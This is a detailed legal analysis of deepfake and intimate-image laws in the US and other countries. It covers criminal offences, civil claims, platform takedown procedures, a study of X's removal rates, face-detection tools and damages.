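An old contract could defeat an athlete's claim under the NO FAKES Act, but it is a much weaker defence for someone who publishes a sexual image. The TAKE IT DOWN Act recognises only consent that a person gives consciously and voluntarily, without fraud, coercion or misrepresentation. A woman who lets her boyfriend photograph her, or sends him the picture herself, has not thereby agreed to its publication. Intimate image laws protect people's control over how others see them sexually, which does not depend on their market value, and none of the laws in this section requires the victim to be famous.

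By August 2025, all fifty American states and the District of Columbia had laws against sharing intimate images without consent, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. However, many of those laws did not cover synthetic images. The federal Act leaves these laws in place and adds a national offence.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes

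Since 19 May 2025 it has been a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person through an online service, if the prosecution can also prove the facts in the table. An image is intimate if it shows uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus or a female nipple, or shows sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. A synthetic image, which the Act calls a "digital forgery", must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person could not tell it from a genuine one.

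| | Real image of an adult | Forgery of an adult | Real or forged image of a minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy or consent | The publisher knew or should have known that she expected privacy when someone took or obtained the image | She did not consent to publication | Nothing to prove |
| Earlier exposure | She had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting | Same | Nothing to prove |
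| Public concern | What it shows is not a matter of public concern | Same | Nothing to prove |
| Purpose or effect | The publisher intended harm, or harm resulted | Same | The publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone |
| Longest prison term | 2 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Longest term for a threat to publish | 2 years | 18 months | 3 years if real, 30 months if forged |

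If the victim is an adult, either intending harm or causing it is enough. A man who posts a fake image of a colleague to amuse strangers, hoping she never sees it, commits the offence if she does see it and suffers psychologically. If the victim is a minor, prosecutors must prove the publisher's purpose but not harm. The offence excludes child pornography because other federal laws punish it more severely. For minors, it is therefore most useful when nude pictures of teenagers are not sexual enough to fall under those laws.

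A convicted publisher must also pay restitution to the victim and forfeit any profits and the devices used. Prosecutors believe the first person convicted was an Ohio man who harassed women with AI-generated sexual images, according to the ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted*.

The offence covers publishing but not making, so a boy who creates a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it on his phone does not commit it. Sending the picture to one friend may not be a crime either, because the Act does not define "publish" and the Congressional Research Service thinks a court could decide that a message to one person is not publication. At least one federal court has read a similar word more broadly, but courts usually resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

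The definition of an intimate image also excludes much of what users asked Grok to make. A fake picture of a real woman in a bikini shows none of the body parts the definition lists, so publishing it would be an offence only if it showed sexually explicit conduct.

The Act gives victims no right to sue. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is sponsoring a bill that would create one. In January 2026, she said the bill would add "recourse and restitution" to the removal that the Act already provides, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates in Calling to Pass DEFIANCE* (2026). The Act does already provide restitution, but only after a conviction, and a victim cannot make a prosecutor bring a case.

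### The 2022 right to sue

Congress had already given victims a civil claim in 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, people can sue anyone who disclosed an intimate image of them, if the discloser knew they had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether they had. Disclosure includes transferring an image, so sending it to one friend is enough. Successful claimants can choose a fixed $150,000 instead of proving their losses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sharing of Intimate Images Without Consent*, a guide for victims, explains that claimants can prove lack of consent with their own testimony, but that the government cannot represent them.

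A relative can take over the claim of a victim who has died. Unlike most American laws on the likenesses of the dead, the law does not require the victim's likeness to have had commercial value. The parents of a girl who killed herself after a classmate circulated sexual images of her could therefore sue the classmate.

It is much less clear that any of this applies to synthetic images. The 2022 law covers a picture of the uncovered genitals "of an identifiable individual", but in a nudified photograph the face is the victim's and the rest is generated by software. A defendant can argue that the picture does not show her genitals. The victim can reply that the law requires only that her body appear "in whole or in part", and that the picture plainly presents the naked body as hers.

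The Congressional Research Service explains that the TAKE IT DOWN Act supports arguments both for and against reading the 2022 law to cover digital forgeries. In 2025 Congress created separate offences for intimate images and digital forgeries and left the 2022 law unchanged, which suggests that it thought the older law covered only real pictures. But the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of "intimate visual depiction", the same term the 2022 law uses, and calls the other type "authentic". That adjective would be unnecessary if all intimate visual depictions were authentic. This second argument seems slightly better as a reading of the words, but a victim who relies on it has to pay a lawyer to test it.

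One family took that risk in early 2024, when the parents of a girl at a school in Westfield, New Jersey, sued a boy who had allegedly made and shared fake nudes of her. They asked for $150,000 per image, the amount in the 2022 law. By then, the police had confirmed that nobody would face criminal charges, according to WPG Talk Radio's *NJ teen victim of AI nudes sues student accused of spreading them*.

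### What the DEFIANCE Act would add

The DEFIANCE Act would settle the question by extending the 2022 right to realistic synthetic images. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by 2 December, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. The bill will lapse if the House does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The Senate's text, U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, goes well beyond people who share fakes. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly did one of the following without her consent:

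- disclosed the fake;
- made it or possessed it, intending to disclose it;
- asked for it and received it;
- made it without intending to disclose it, if they knew that this was likely to harm her or recklessly ignored the risk.

The third category would include people who post a woman's photograph on a forum such as 4chan and ask strangers to digitally undress her, but only if someone does so. The bill would not cover someone who only looks at a fake, or who keeps a copy they did not ask for and do not plan to share.

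The defendant must have acted knowingly, but he need only have been reckless about whether the victim consented, meaning that he ignored an obvious risk that she had not. A man who forwards a video labelled as a deepfake of a named actress could hardly say that he assumed she had agreed. He has a better defence if he forwards an unlabelled video of a woman he takes to be a professional performer, and that defence would help him most when he could not have recognised the victim.

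Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the DEFIANCE Act bill requires that a fake look real, but it adds that labels and context make no difference. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such rule, so a defendant who writes "AI" across a fake nude can argue that no reasonable person would mistake it for a photograph. Neither measure would cover a crude fake, however humiliating it was.

A victim would have ten years to sue from the date she discovered the fake or turned 18, whichever came later. A girl who finds a fake of herself at 15 would have until she is 28. The 2022 law sets no deadline, so the general four-year limit for newer federal claims applies.

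Under the bill, a court "may" let a claimant use a pseudonym, and may also seal documents and keep the images in its own custody. Several accounts overstate these privacy protections. Aikey (2026), for example, writes that the bill would let all claimants use pseudonyms. Judges can already permit pseudonyms under their general powers. In July 2026 a federal judge in California let a group of women suing xAI over sexual fakes made with Grok stay anonymous, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). The bill would make such orders easier to get, but a student would still have to ask for one, and she wouldn't know when she filed her case whether the court would grant it. Anonymity probably matters more to her than to a film star, whose name is already attached to the fakes, because a future employer who searches for the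 student's name might otherwise find the lawsuit first.

Victims would mostly still be unable to sue platforms. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to the 2024 version because she thought platforms that tried in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits, as Semblen records. But the current text leaves other federal laws, including Section 230, unchanged. In February 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal district judge in Texas, held in *Doe v. X Corp.* that Section 230 blocked a claim against X under the 2022 law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *X and XXX (but No XX)* (2026) reproduces his reasoning that Section 230's exception for intellectual property did not apply because the 2022 law protects privacy, regardless of who owns the copyright in the picture. The same reasoning would apply to a claim over a fake.

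So the victim needs to find the person who made or shared the image. She could ask the court to order a platform or internet provider to identify an anonymous account, but Aikey warns that this may fail if the user was abroad or on public Wi-Fi, and worries that the right could prove "largely symbolic". That seems too pessimistic for many ordinary victims. Fakes of an actress mostly come from strangers, but a student's classmates often know who made hers. The maker's age is more likely to be the obstacle in her case, since he may be only fifteen.

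### Making, requesting and viewing in other countries

Several other countries punish people whom the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not. The table shows the law on synthetic sexual images of adults as of December 2026. Separate, usually harsher laws cover sexual images of children.

| | In force | Sharing | Making only | Requesting | Possessing or viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, TAKE IT DOWN Act | May 2025 | Yes, if published | No | No | No |
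| England and Wales | Sharing, January 2024; making and requesting, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU directive | National laws due by 14 June 2027 | Yes, if made public and likely to cause serious harm | No | No | No |
| South Korea | Current rules since October 2024 | Yes | Yes | No separate offence | Yes |
| Australia, federal law | September 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |

In England and Wales, someone who shares an intimate image without consent can go to prison for up to six months, even with no bad motive, unless they reasonably believed the person shown had consented. The maximum is two years if they wanted to distress that person or to get sexual gratification. Newer offences, which took effect a few weeks after the Grok scandal, make it a crime to create a synthetic intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody does. The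 English definition of an intimate image also includes images of people in their underwear, so it covers some pictures that American law does not.

The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to make certain acts criminal by 14 June 2027, but victims cannot use it directly as a criminal law. Some states, including France, already have suitable offences. The directive's rule on synthetic images covers only material that makes someone appear to be engaged in "sexually explicit activities", so a state that copied the wording exactly might not cover a fake that merely shows a woman standing naked. States may go further than the directive requires. Denmark does not have to follow it because it has an opt-out from EU criminal law.

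South Korea has the widest of these laws. In August 2024 journalists exposed chat rooms on the messaging service Telegram where men and boys exchanged sexual fakes of women they knew. Some rooms were dedicated to particular schools. Within weeks the National Assembly raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing such fakes to seven years. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker intended to distribute them. Anyone who buys, possesses or watches one can go to prison for up to three years. The law also covers altered voice recordings if they are sexual.

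It is a federal crime in Australia to send sexual material showing an adult, knowing that the adult has not consented or being reckless about whether they have. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made or altered the material. Making a fake without sharing it is not a federal crime, but some states punish it.

Laws against making or requesting sexual fakes matter most to private individuals. Someone who wants a fake of a film star can usually find one already published, but a man who wants a fake of his colleague has to make it or ask for it, and he may never post it. English and South Korean law criminalise this conduct, while American federal law does not. The practical difference is limited because a victim who never hears of a fake cannot report it. The English offence helps mainly when the victim or the police find a picture that was never posted,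 for example by searching the offender's phone.

Punishing people who only view a fake is harder to justify. Supporters can say that viewers create the demand and that each new viewer humiliates the victim again. But a pupil who opens a message in a class chat may not know what is in it, and proving what somebody watched usually requires searching their devices. In the United States, such a law would also be open to challenge under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the government cannot punish people merely for possessing obscene material at home.

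### When public figures and sex workers have weaker claims

Intimate image laws do not favor famous victims, and American law can put them at a disadvantage. In a TAKE IT DOWN Act case involving an adult, prosecutors must prove that the image does not show a matter of public concern. Courts have defined such matters broadly, to include any subject of legitimate news interest. That definition may help a defendant who posted a picture of a politician, though it rarely helps one who posted a fake of a student.

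Katie Hill, a former member of Congress, sued the *Daily Mail* under California's intimate image law after it published real nude photographs of her without her consent. In 2021 a Los Angeles judge dismissed her claim because the pictures bore on her character and fitness for office. They appeared to show her with a member of her campaign staff, so there was a genuine story behind them. That argument is much weaker for a fake, which depicts something that never happened, but satire may still be protected. In July 2025 the television comedy *South Park* broadcast a realistic deepfake of Donald Trump walking naked through a desert. A prosecution would almost certainly have failed because the scene was obviously political commentary.

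The condition about voluntary exposure affects a different group, people who have already appeared nude in public or commercial work. Suppose someone publishes a fake sex scene of an actress who once appeared nude in a film. The prosecution must prove that she had not voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. She has done so if those words mean her naked body, but not if they mean this particular scene, which never took place. The second reading is fairer, but a defendant could object that almost every fake would then meet the condition, making it pointless. The prosecution could answer that the condition would still exclude from the offence minor alterations of scenes she really performed.

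Sex workers face this problem most often, and the 2022 right to sue excludes them more explicitly. It does not cover commercial pornography unless someone produced it by force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. The claimant in *Doe v. X* sold sexual videos of himself on the subscription site OnlyFans and had also performed for several studios. Somebody copied his videos to X. He argued that this person had obtained them by fraud because they had promised to obey the sites' terms. O'Connor rejected this argument because almost any unauthorised copy would then count as fraud and the exclusion would have no effect. In his view, the law protects people who meant to keep their images private.

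That may be a defensible rule for real videos, since performers who own the copyright can rely on it instead. It suits fakes badly, because a performer who sells videos of certain acts has not agreed to appear in others, and her job depends on being able to refuse. The DEFIANCE Act would still extend the exclusion to fakes. Read literally, it might even protect someone who pastes a private individual's face into a commercial pornographic film, since the film was commercial pornography before he altered it. O'Connor's reasoning suggests the exclusion would not apply there, because the private individual never put anything on the market, but the drafters could have avoided the doubt.

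English law handles this better because its exception for sharing a picture that the person had already agreed to make public depends on the history of that picture, not on the person's occupation. A performer is therefore still protected against a fake she had no part in.

However, the American conditions help intimate image laws survive free speech challenges. The highest courts of six states have upheld such laws, most of them under the strictest constitutional test, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the upheld laws tend to have similar exceptions. A law without these exceptions would protect politicians and sex workers better, but only until a court struck it down. The public concern test is therefore probably worth keeping, despite the protection it removes. Excluding sex workers from claims over fakes is much harder to defend on free speech grounds, since an invented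 sex scene adds no more to public debate when the woman depicted also sells real sexual images.

### One teacher, two fakes

For ordinary people, the most important distinction is between sexual fakes and all other fakes. Suppose a pupil runs a teacher's staff photograph through a nudification tool at a friend's request and posts the result on a public account. He later clones her voice and posts a recording in which she seems to make racist remarks about her class.

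Posting the fake nude is a federal crime in the United States if the image is realistic. The law's other conditions are met, because the victim never exposed herself in public, her body is not a matter of public concern, and she has suffered harm. She can also demand that the platform remove the image within 48 hours. She can try to sue the pupil under the 2022 law, but it is unclear whether that law applies. The DEFIANCE Act would remove that doubt and let her sue the friend as well. In England, both pupils would have committed offences before anybody posted the image. In South Korea, classmates who saved it would also have committed an offence.

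None of these laws covers the racist recording. The American, English and European offences concern pictures or videos, and South Korea's rule on altered voices applies only to sexual material. Yet the recording may do her more damage than the nude, because parents who hear it may believe it and want her dismissed, while colleagues who see the nude will probably guess that it is fake and sympathise with her.

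A teacher harmed by a fake recording of her voice would have to rely on laws other than those against sexual images. She could sue for defamation, since the recording is false and harms her reputation, but some American courts treat public school teachers as public officials, who must prove actual malice. She would then have little chance against a parent who shared the recording in good faith. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would give her a claim, as would the NO FAKES Act if Congress passed it. New Jersey's deepfake law covers deceptive sound recordings, as NJPSA's *What Schools Should Know About New State and Federal Laws on Deepfakes* explains, but the maker must have intended the recording to further another offence, such as harassment. Italy has a broader law, in force since October 2025, which makes it a crime to cause someone unjust harm by spreading a deceptive AI-generated image, video or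 voice, whether or not it is sexual.

Legislators have reasons to treat sexual images separately. A moderator can usually see that a picture is sexual, and the woman in it can say whether she consented, but deciding whether a recording is fake may take an expert several days. A ban on every humiliating fake would also cover a good deal of satire, and politicians would be among the first to use it. A wider law would therefore need careful drafting, perhaps limiting it to realistic fakes that the publisher knows are false and presents as genuine. But a law limited to sexual images does little for a teacher whose school suspends her over another kind of fake. When the Maryland principal's case ended in 2025, the athletic director went to jail for four months for disrupting school operations, not for making a fake.

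## How quickly platforms remove a fake, and for whom

Even if the person who made a fake is jailed, the victim usually has to persuade a platform to take it down. In the United States, the platform's response depends heavily on the legal grounds for her complaint. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice may have to pay damages, but Section 230 normally protects it from defamation and privacy claims whether or not it acts. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to act on a complaint about an intimate image. A single fake nude could give the victim grounds for all of these complaints.

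### When a likeness counts as property

Karen Hepp presents a morning television programme in Philadelphia. In 2018 colleagues told her that a photograph of her, apparently from a convenience store's security camera, was circulating online. It had appeared in advertisements for dating services and erectile dysfunction drugs, including one for a dating app on Facebook. She sued Facebook under Pennsylvania's right of publicity statute, but the trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

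He was following *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a case about the exception for laws "pertaining to intellectual property". Perfect 10 published an adult magazine and claimed the publicity rights of its models. It sued companies that hosted, or processed payments for, websites showing pictures allegedly stolen from it. The Ninth Circuit held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law, which in practice means copyright, trademarks and patents. *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Publicity Rights Claims* (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog, summarises the court's reasoning that a website would otherwise face a mixture of state laws it could not manage. The right of publicity is state law, so Perfect 10's publicity claim failed.

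In the Third Circuit's *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), two of the three judges disagreed with the Ninth Circuit's rule. They reasoned that Congress had written "any law", whereas elsewhere in the same subsection it specified state or federal law when it meant only one. Some legal dictionaries they consulted listed publicity rights under "intellectual property", and others listed trademarks, which the judges thought very similar to publicity rights because both protect commercial goodwill. The third judge, Robert Cowen, preferred the Ninth Circuit's rule and expected the majority's reading to bring a stream of confusing state claims.

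Hepp's victory helps few private individuals. The majority called its ruling narrow, partly because Pennsylvania's statute covers only people whose name or likeness has commercial value. It gave no opinion on other states' laws or on Hepp's second claim, which she brought under Pennsylvania's judge-made law. If the camera had photographed a nurse whose likeness had no commercial value, and the same dating app had used her picture, she could not sue under the statute. Facebook would argue that her judge-made claim concerned privacy, and if a court agreed, Section 230 would block it.

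Yet the nurse's complaint might be much the same as Hepp's. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Third Circuit Holds that Newscaster's Right of Publicity Claim can Proceed* notes that Hepp objected partly because the advertisements were sexually degrading. She got past Section 230 only because she also had an endorsement to sell.

One argument for drawing the line there is that if every claim about distress counted as intellectual property, lawyers could relabel almost any complaint about a photograph, and little of Section 230 would remain. Digital rights groups, including EFF, made similar arguments in support of the platforms, while the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported Hepp. But the line separates claimants by what they could have earned, which doesn't affect how hard it would be for Facebook to take down an advertisement.

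Even Hepp won only part of her case. She had also sued Reddit and Imgur, where users had shared the photograph, but the judges held that a Pennsylvania court had no jurisdiction over either company. Both are based in California, and if she sued them in a federal court there, the *CCBill* rule would apply and she would probably lose.

The U.S. Senate's NO FAKES bill would remove this obstacle for digital replicas. It would be a federal intellectual property law, so claims under it could proceed even on the Ninth Circuit's reading. The nurse would then have the same access to a court as Hepp if an advertiser generated her face, but the bill would not help her if the advertiser used a real photograph, as happened to Hepp.

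### Fifty nude pictures on X

The clearest evidence that labels affect removal comes from an experiment on X in 2024. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, generated nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They used facial recognition software and reverse image searches to check that the faces matched nobody real. They opened ten new accounts and posted all five pictures from each, with hashtags popular on sexual posts.

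The researchers waited at least ten days, during which X removed none of the 50 posts. Then, posing as the women, they reported the posts from five accounts as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules prohibit. About a week later, they reported the other accounts' posts as copyright infringement. The core message was almost the same in both kinds of report. Writing as each woman, they said that she did not consent and asked X to remove the picture immediately. In the nudity reports they added that the photograph was of her, and in the copyright reports they added that she owned the copyright, along with the formal statements that the law requires.

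| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, average 20.3 | No removals |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The sample was small and covered one platform over a few weeks. If X's true removal rate for such nudity reports were 11%, 25 reports in a row would still fail about one time in 20. The reports also may not have been independent, since they concerned the same five pictures and arrived within two days. All the women appeared young and white. The posts averaged only eight views, so the results don't show how X would have treated a fake with a large audience.

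None of this explains the gap between the two groups, since the posts in the copyright group had just as few views. X seems to have accepted the reporter's claim of copyright ownership but ignored what she said about consent. It might have found consent harder to judge, because it allows consensual sexual material and a picture rarely shows whether its subject agreed to publication. But its staff could not tell who owned the copyright either, and probably nobody did, since American copyright law does not protect pictures that a machine generates without human authorship.

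The two kinds of report also had different legal consequences. A platform is protected from damages over its users' copyright infringement only if it removes material promptly after a valid notice. In 2024, no federal law required X to act on a report of a nude image of an adult. Li told the University of Michigan that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*).

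Publicity can also get a fake removed quickly. In January 2024, a sexual fake of Taylor Swift drew 47 million views and stayed on X for about 17 hours, slightly less than the average removal time for copyright reports. X then blocked searches for her name for a couple of days. This was not a controlled comparison, and the removal came too late to prevent the damage, but a student whose fake had eight views could not have expected a similar response.

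Since the experiment, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rules have exposed platforms to a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, so a report about a nude image now has legal pressure behind it too. The study's conference publication date is October 2026, but its results describe X before that pressure existed. Finding out whether X now treats the two kinds of report alike would require repeating the experiment.

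### Why copyright seldom helps

The victim of a fake seldom owns the copyright in the picture used to make it. A school portrait belongs to the photographer or the photography company, and a picture a woman's boyfriend took of her belongs to him, even if he later uses it against her. When someone puts her face on a performer's body in a pornographic film, most of what appears on screen belongs to the film's producer.

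Selfies are the main exception. If a student took the original picture herself, and the nudification tool kept her face and the room behind her, the fake copies part of her photograph and she can honestly send a copyright notice. Studios and press photographers own most pictures of film stars, so the stars are in no better legal position. But studios employ people to send these notices, and a star can buy the rights to a photograph.

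A copyright notice also poses a risk, mainly to private individuals. X's form asked for the sender's full name and street address, and X passed the complaint on to the person who posted the picture. A woman reporting a former partner might therefore tell him where she now lives, while an actress could have her lawyer send the notice and give the office address. The wording also matters. When the researchers sent a short copyright message in a trial run, X left the picture up and asked for more information.

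Copyright claims worked for five invented women, and X might well believe a real victim who falsely claimed to own the copyright. But American law makes people liable for knowingly false copyright notices, so a careful victim would not send one.

Copyright is also much less effective on smaller sites. In *A Law of One's Own* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues tracked web addresses listed in copyright notices about intimate images, most of them real rather than fake. Only 4% were gone from the host site within 48 hours, and 53% were still up after 61 days. Google took a median of 11.7 days to remove the addresses from its search results. The notices came from an archive of complaints to companies such as Google. Some host sites may never have received one, so the 4% probably understates how well notices sent to hosts work. But many hosts are outside the United States and have little reason to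 fear its copyright law.

The people who sent these notices were mostly protecting a business. The researchers classed 1,514 notices as commercial, such as an agent's objection to copies of a performer's subscription videos, and only 50 as concerning private images. Few of the performers would count as celebrities, but they own what they sell and often have someone to defend it.

### Two removal procedures

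The TAKE IT DOWN Act lets victims of nonconsensual intimate images request removal without claiming a property right. The NO FAKES bill would add a second removal procedure that covers all kinds of digital replicas and more closely resembles copyright law.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | NO FAKES bill, committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send a request | The person shown, or someone she authorises | The same people, plus heirs, licensees and an artist's record company |
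| What the sender must state | A good faith belief that she did not consent | A good faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies |
| Deadline | 48 hours | As soon as technologically and practically feasible |
| Copies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | User-upload sites must remove matching copies that appear later |
| Uploader's reply | No procedure | Notarised counter-notice |
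| Penalty for a false request | None in the Act | At least $25,000 |

A student can use the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal procedure without a lawyer. Her request must include a physical or electronic signature, enough information to find the picture, a brief statement that she did not consent, and contact details. She doesn't have to give a street address or swear an oath. The platform must explain the process in plain language and remove the picture within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, a deadline she can track herself.

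A victim first has to find the right form. On 19 May 2026, the day the 48-hour removal duty began, Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* found no option for deepfakes in the reporting menus it tried in Snap's app. It found no way to report them on Roblox either, although the company promised one that day. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 American victims of intimate image abuse, who described having to look at the material again and fit what had happened into narrow categories. The interviews took place before the duty began, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to volunteer, but a legal deadline does not make reporting menus less confusing.

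The rule on copies covers only *known* identical copies on the same platform, so it may miss a cropped version or a copy that nobody has pointed out. Before the Act, the researchers who tested X found that reporting one picture did not remove its duplicate, even from the same account. The Act should improve on that, but the student must still send a separate request to each new site and keep checking for more copies, which a film star can pay a company to do.

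The removal duty also covers more than the Act's criminal offence. It has no exception for matters of public concern or for people who have appeared nude in public, so performers and politicians can use it on the same terms as anyone else. Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to use the bill himself. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship".

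The incentives support at least part of that criticism. A platform has legal immunity if it removes a lawful picture in good faith because the facts made it look unlawful. Suppose a post is worth $1 to the platform, and the regulator penalises one wrongful refusal in a thousand, at about $53,000 each. Ignoring a valid request then costs about $53 on average, so the platform saves money by removing any post when it sees more than about a 2% chance that the request is valid. This helps victims who have no proof, but it also helps people who falsely report an adult performer's lawful pictures, and the Act gives the performer no right to reply.

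The NO FAKES bill would penalize false removal requests, which could deter people without lawyers. The teacher in the earlier example, whose pupil cloned her voice to make a racist recording, would need to state that no exception for satire, news or commentary applied to have it removed. If she had not considered the question in good faith, the bill would treat her statement as a knowing misrepresentation. The penalty would be $25,000, or the other side's losses and legal fees if those came to more. She should owe nothing for an honest mistake if she had considered the question in good faith, but she might not know that, and $25,000 is a large part of a teacher's annual pay but a minor expense for a record company.

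A pupil who lied in a counter-notice would face the same penalty. To send one, he would also have to sign in front of a notary, give his address and telephone number, explain why the recording was lawful, and agree that a federal court could hear the case. Few anonymous fifteen-year-olds will do that, so for most school fakes a valid notice would probably end the matter on that site.

A determined adult or a company might well reply with a counter-notice, which would make the procedure much harder for the teacher. The platform would send her a copy and could restore the recording 14 days later unless she had sued. It could also choose to leave the recording down, but she couldn't count on that. A record company's lawyers can file a lawsuit in that time, but the teacher would first have to find a lawyer and a way to pay one.

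The bill's deadline, "as soon as feasible", is also less useful to her. It could mean a few minutes at a large platform, but if the platform took a week, she would have to argue about what its staff and software could have done. If the platform left the recording up because it reasonably but wrongly believed it was real, it would owe only her actual losses, provided that it had registered an agent to receive notices. Those losses might be small for her and very large for a singer, so when moderators cannot tell whether a voice is real, the platform takes a bigger financial risk by refusing the singer's request.

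But the bill would help ordinary people more than the Act does when someone uploads new copies later. Once a user-upload site had processed a valid notice, it would have to take down every later upload that matched the fake's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file or recording. The teacher would not have to search the site for new copies every week. Copies already online would need their own notices, and an edited version might not match. The victim of a fake nude could use the Act against known copies already on the site and the bill against later ones.

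The bill would also let the teacher find out who posted the recording without first filing a lawsuit. She could send a court clerk her removal notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement of her purpose, and the clerk would order the platform to identify the account holder as far as it could. This would matter more to her than to a star who mainly wants the material taken down, because she may have to work with the person responsible.

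### Two hours in India

India gives platforms much less time. Under rules in force since 20 February 2026, a platform has two hours, down from 24, to act on a complaint about material that shows someone naked or in a sexual act, or that impersonates them electronically, including through altered images. The person affected, or someone acting for them, can complain directly to the platform. A platform that doesn't comply risks losing its legal protection for what users post.

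A separate three-hour limit, down from 36 hours, applies when a court or an authorised government body orders a platform to remove unlawful material. A film star who obtains one of the High Courts' broad orders can use this rule against unauthorised merchandise and other uses that a simple complaint might not cover. But an unknown teacher whose voice is faked could plausibly trigger the two-hour limit by complaining of impersonation, without going to court. On paper, this protects her better than either the TAKE IT DOWN Act or Denmark's bill.

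The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that such short deadlines leave no time for meaningful human review and push platforms towards automatic removal. The objection is strongest for impersonation, because software can recognise nudity fairly well but can't reliably distinguish a malicious fake of a minister from a joke about one. Two hours also leaves a moderator little time to consult a colleague who speaks the language. The deadline that helps private victims therefore also makes it easier for powerful people to have satire removed.

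### Whose face the platforms look for

All these procedures start when somebody finds the fake. Some platforms have built tools to detect fakes, and they offered these tools to famous people first.

YouTube's likeness detection searches new videos for an enrolled person's face. People enrol by supplying an identity document and a short video of their face, and can then review the matches and ask YouTube to remove any fakes. The first users, in December 2024, were actors and athletes represented by Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency. In 2025 YouTube admitted some of its most successful creators, and that October it began opening the tool to everyone in its Partner Program, which shares advertising and other revenue with channels that have enough subscribers and views. In March 2026 it started a trial for government officials, political candidates and journalists. So for at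 least the first fifteen months, a student with no channel could not enrol.

The order is easy to defend as a way to test software. Strangers make many fakes of well-known people, which gives engineers plenty of examples, and the early version sometimes flagged a creator's own genuine clips. Enrolment also means giving Google a scan of one's face, which many private individuals may not want to do. Since 2024 anyone, with or without a channel, has been able to ask YouTube to remove a realistic AI imitation of their face or voice. In deciding, YouTube considers whether the video is satire and whether it shows a public figure, which can count against famous people. But YouTube was not searching for fakes of the student, so she could ask it to remove a video only after learning that the video existed.

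Meta's face matching serves a narrower purpose. In October 2024 the company said it was testing the technology on advertisements it suspected were scams. If an advertisement showed a celebrity's face, the software compared that face with the celebrity's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blocked the advertisement if the faces matched and the offer was fraudulent. It started with a small group of celebrities, then automatically enrolled many more public figures, who could opt out. In March 2025 it extended the system to Britain and the European Union for public figures who opted in. Ordinary users could use face matching for a different purpose, to get back into a locked account.

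It makes sense for a system that detects false endorsements to focus on celebrities, because false endorsements mostly use famous faces. But the system doesn't help a woman who isn't enrolled in it when her holiday photograph appears in a fake advertisement for slimming pills.

Press coverage can affect how quickly a platform removes a fake, even among public figures. In July 2024 Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's moderation decisions, examined two AI-generated nudes, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Facebook removed the American picture automatically because Meta had seen it in news reports and added it to a bank of banned images. A user had reported the Indian picture on Instagram, but Meta closed the report when nobody reviewed it within 48 hours, and did the same with the user's appeal. Meta took the picture down only after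 the Board chose the case. The Board pointed out that many victims of such images are not in the public eye, so there will be no news reports to alert Meta. A fake of a student will normally enter such a bank only after she, or someone acting for her, has found a copy.

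## What a lawsuit costs and what it pays

The person who made a fake loses no money when it is removed. A victim who wants compensation, or an order that stops that person from posting it again, usually has to sue. American law often sets higher fixed damages for sexual fakes than for a fake advertisement showing a film star. But to collect them, the victim has to find the person who made the fake, pay a lawyer and win, and the person must have enough money to pay.

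### The sums on paper

California has separate statutes for a living person's commercial likeness, a dead celebrity's replica and a sexual deepfake. The table compares what a claimant can recover under these statutes, under the federal claim created in 2022, and under two bills that Congress has not passed. Punitive damages are extra money that a court may award to punish the defendant.

| Law | Statutory damages | Other money | Who can recover lawyers' fees |
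|---|---|---|---|
| California, living person's commercial likeness | $750 | Actual losses if higher; profits and punitive damages as well | Whichever side wins |
| California, dead celebrity's replica in a film or recording | $10,000 | Actual losses if higher | Whichever side wins |
| California, sexual deepfake | $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 for malice | Actual losses instead; the defendant's gain and punitive damages as well | A winning victim |
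| Federal claim of 2022 (doubtful for synthetic images) | $150,000 | Actual losses instead | A winning victim |
| DEFIANCE Act bill | $150,000, or $250,000 if linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment | Actual losses and profits instead; punitive damages as well | A winning victim |
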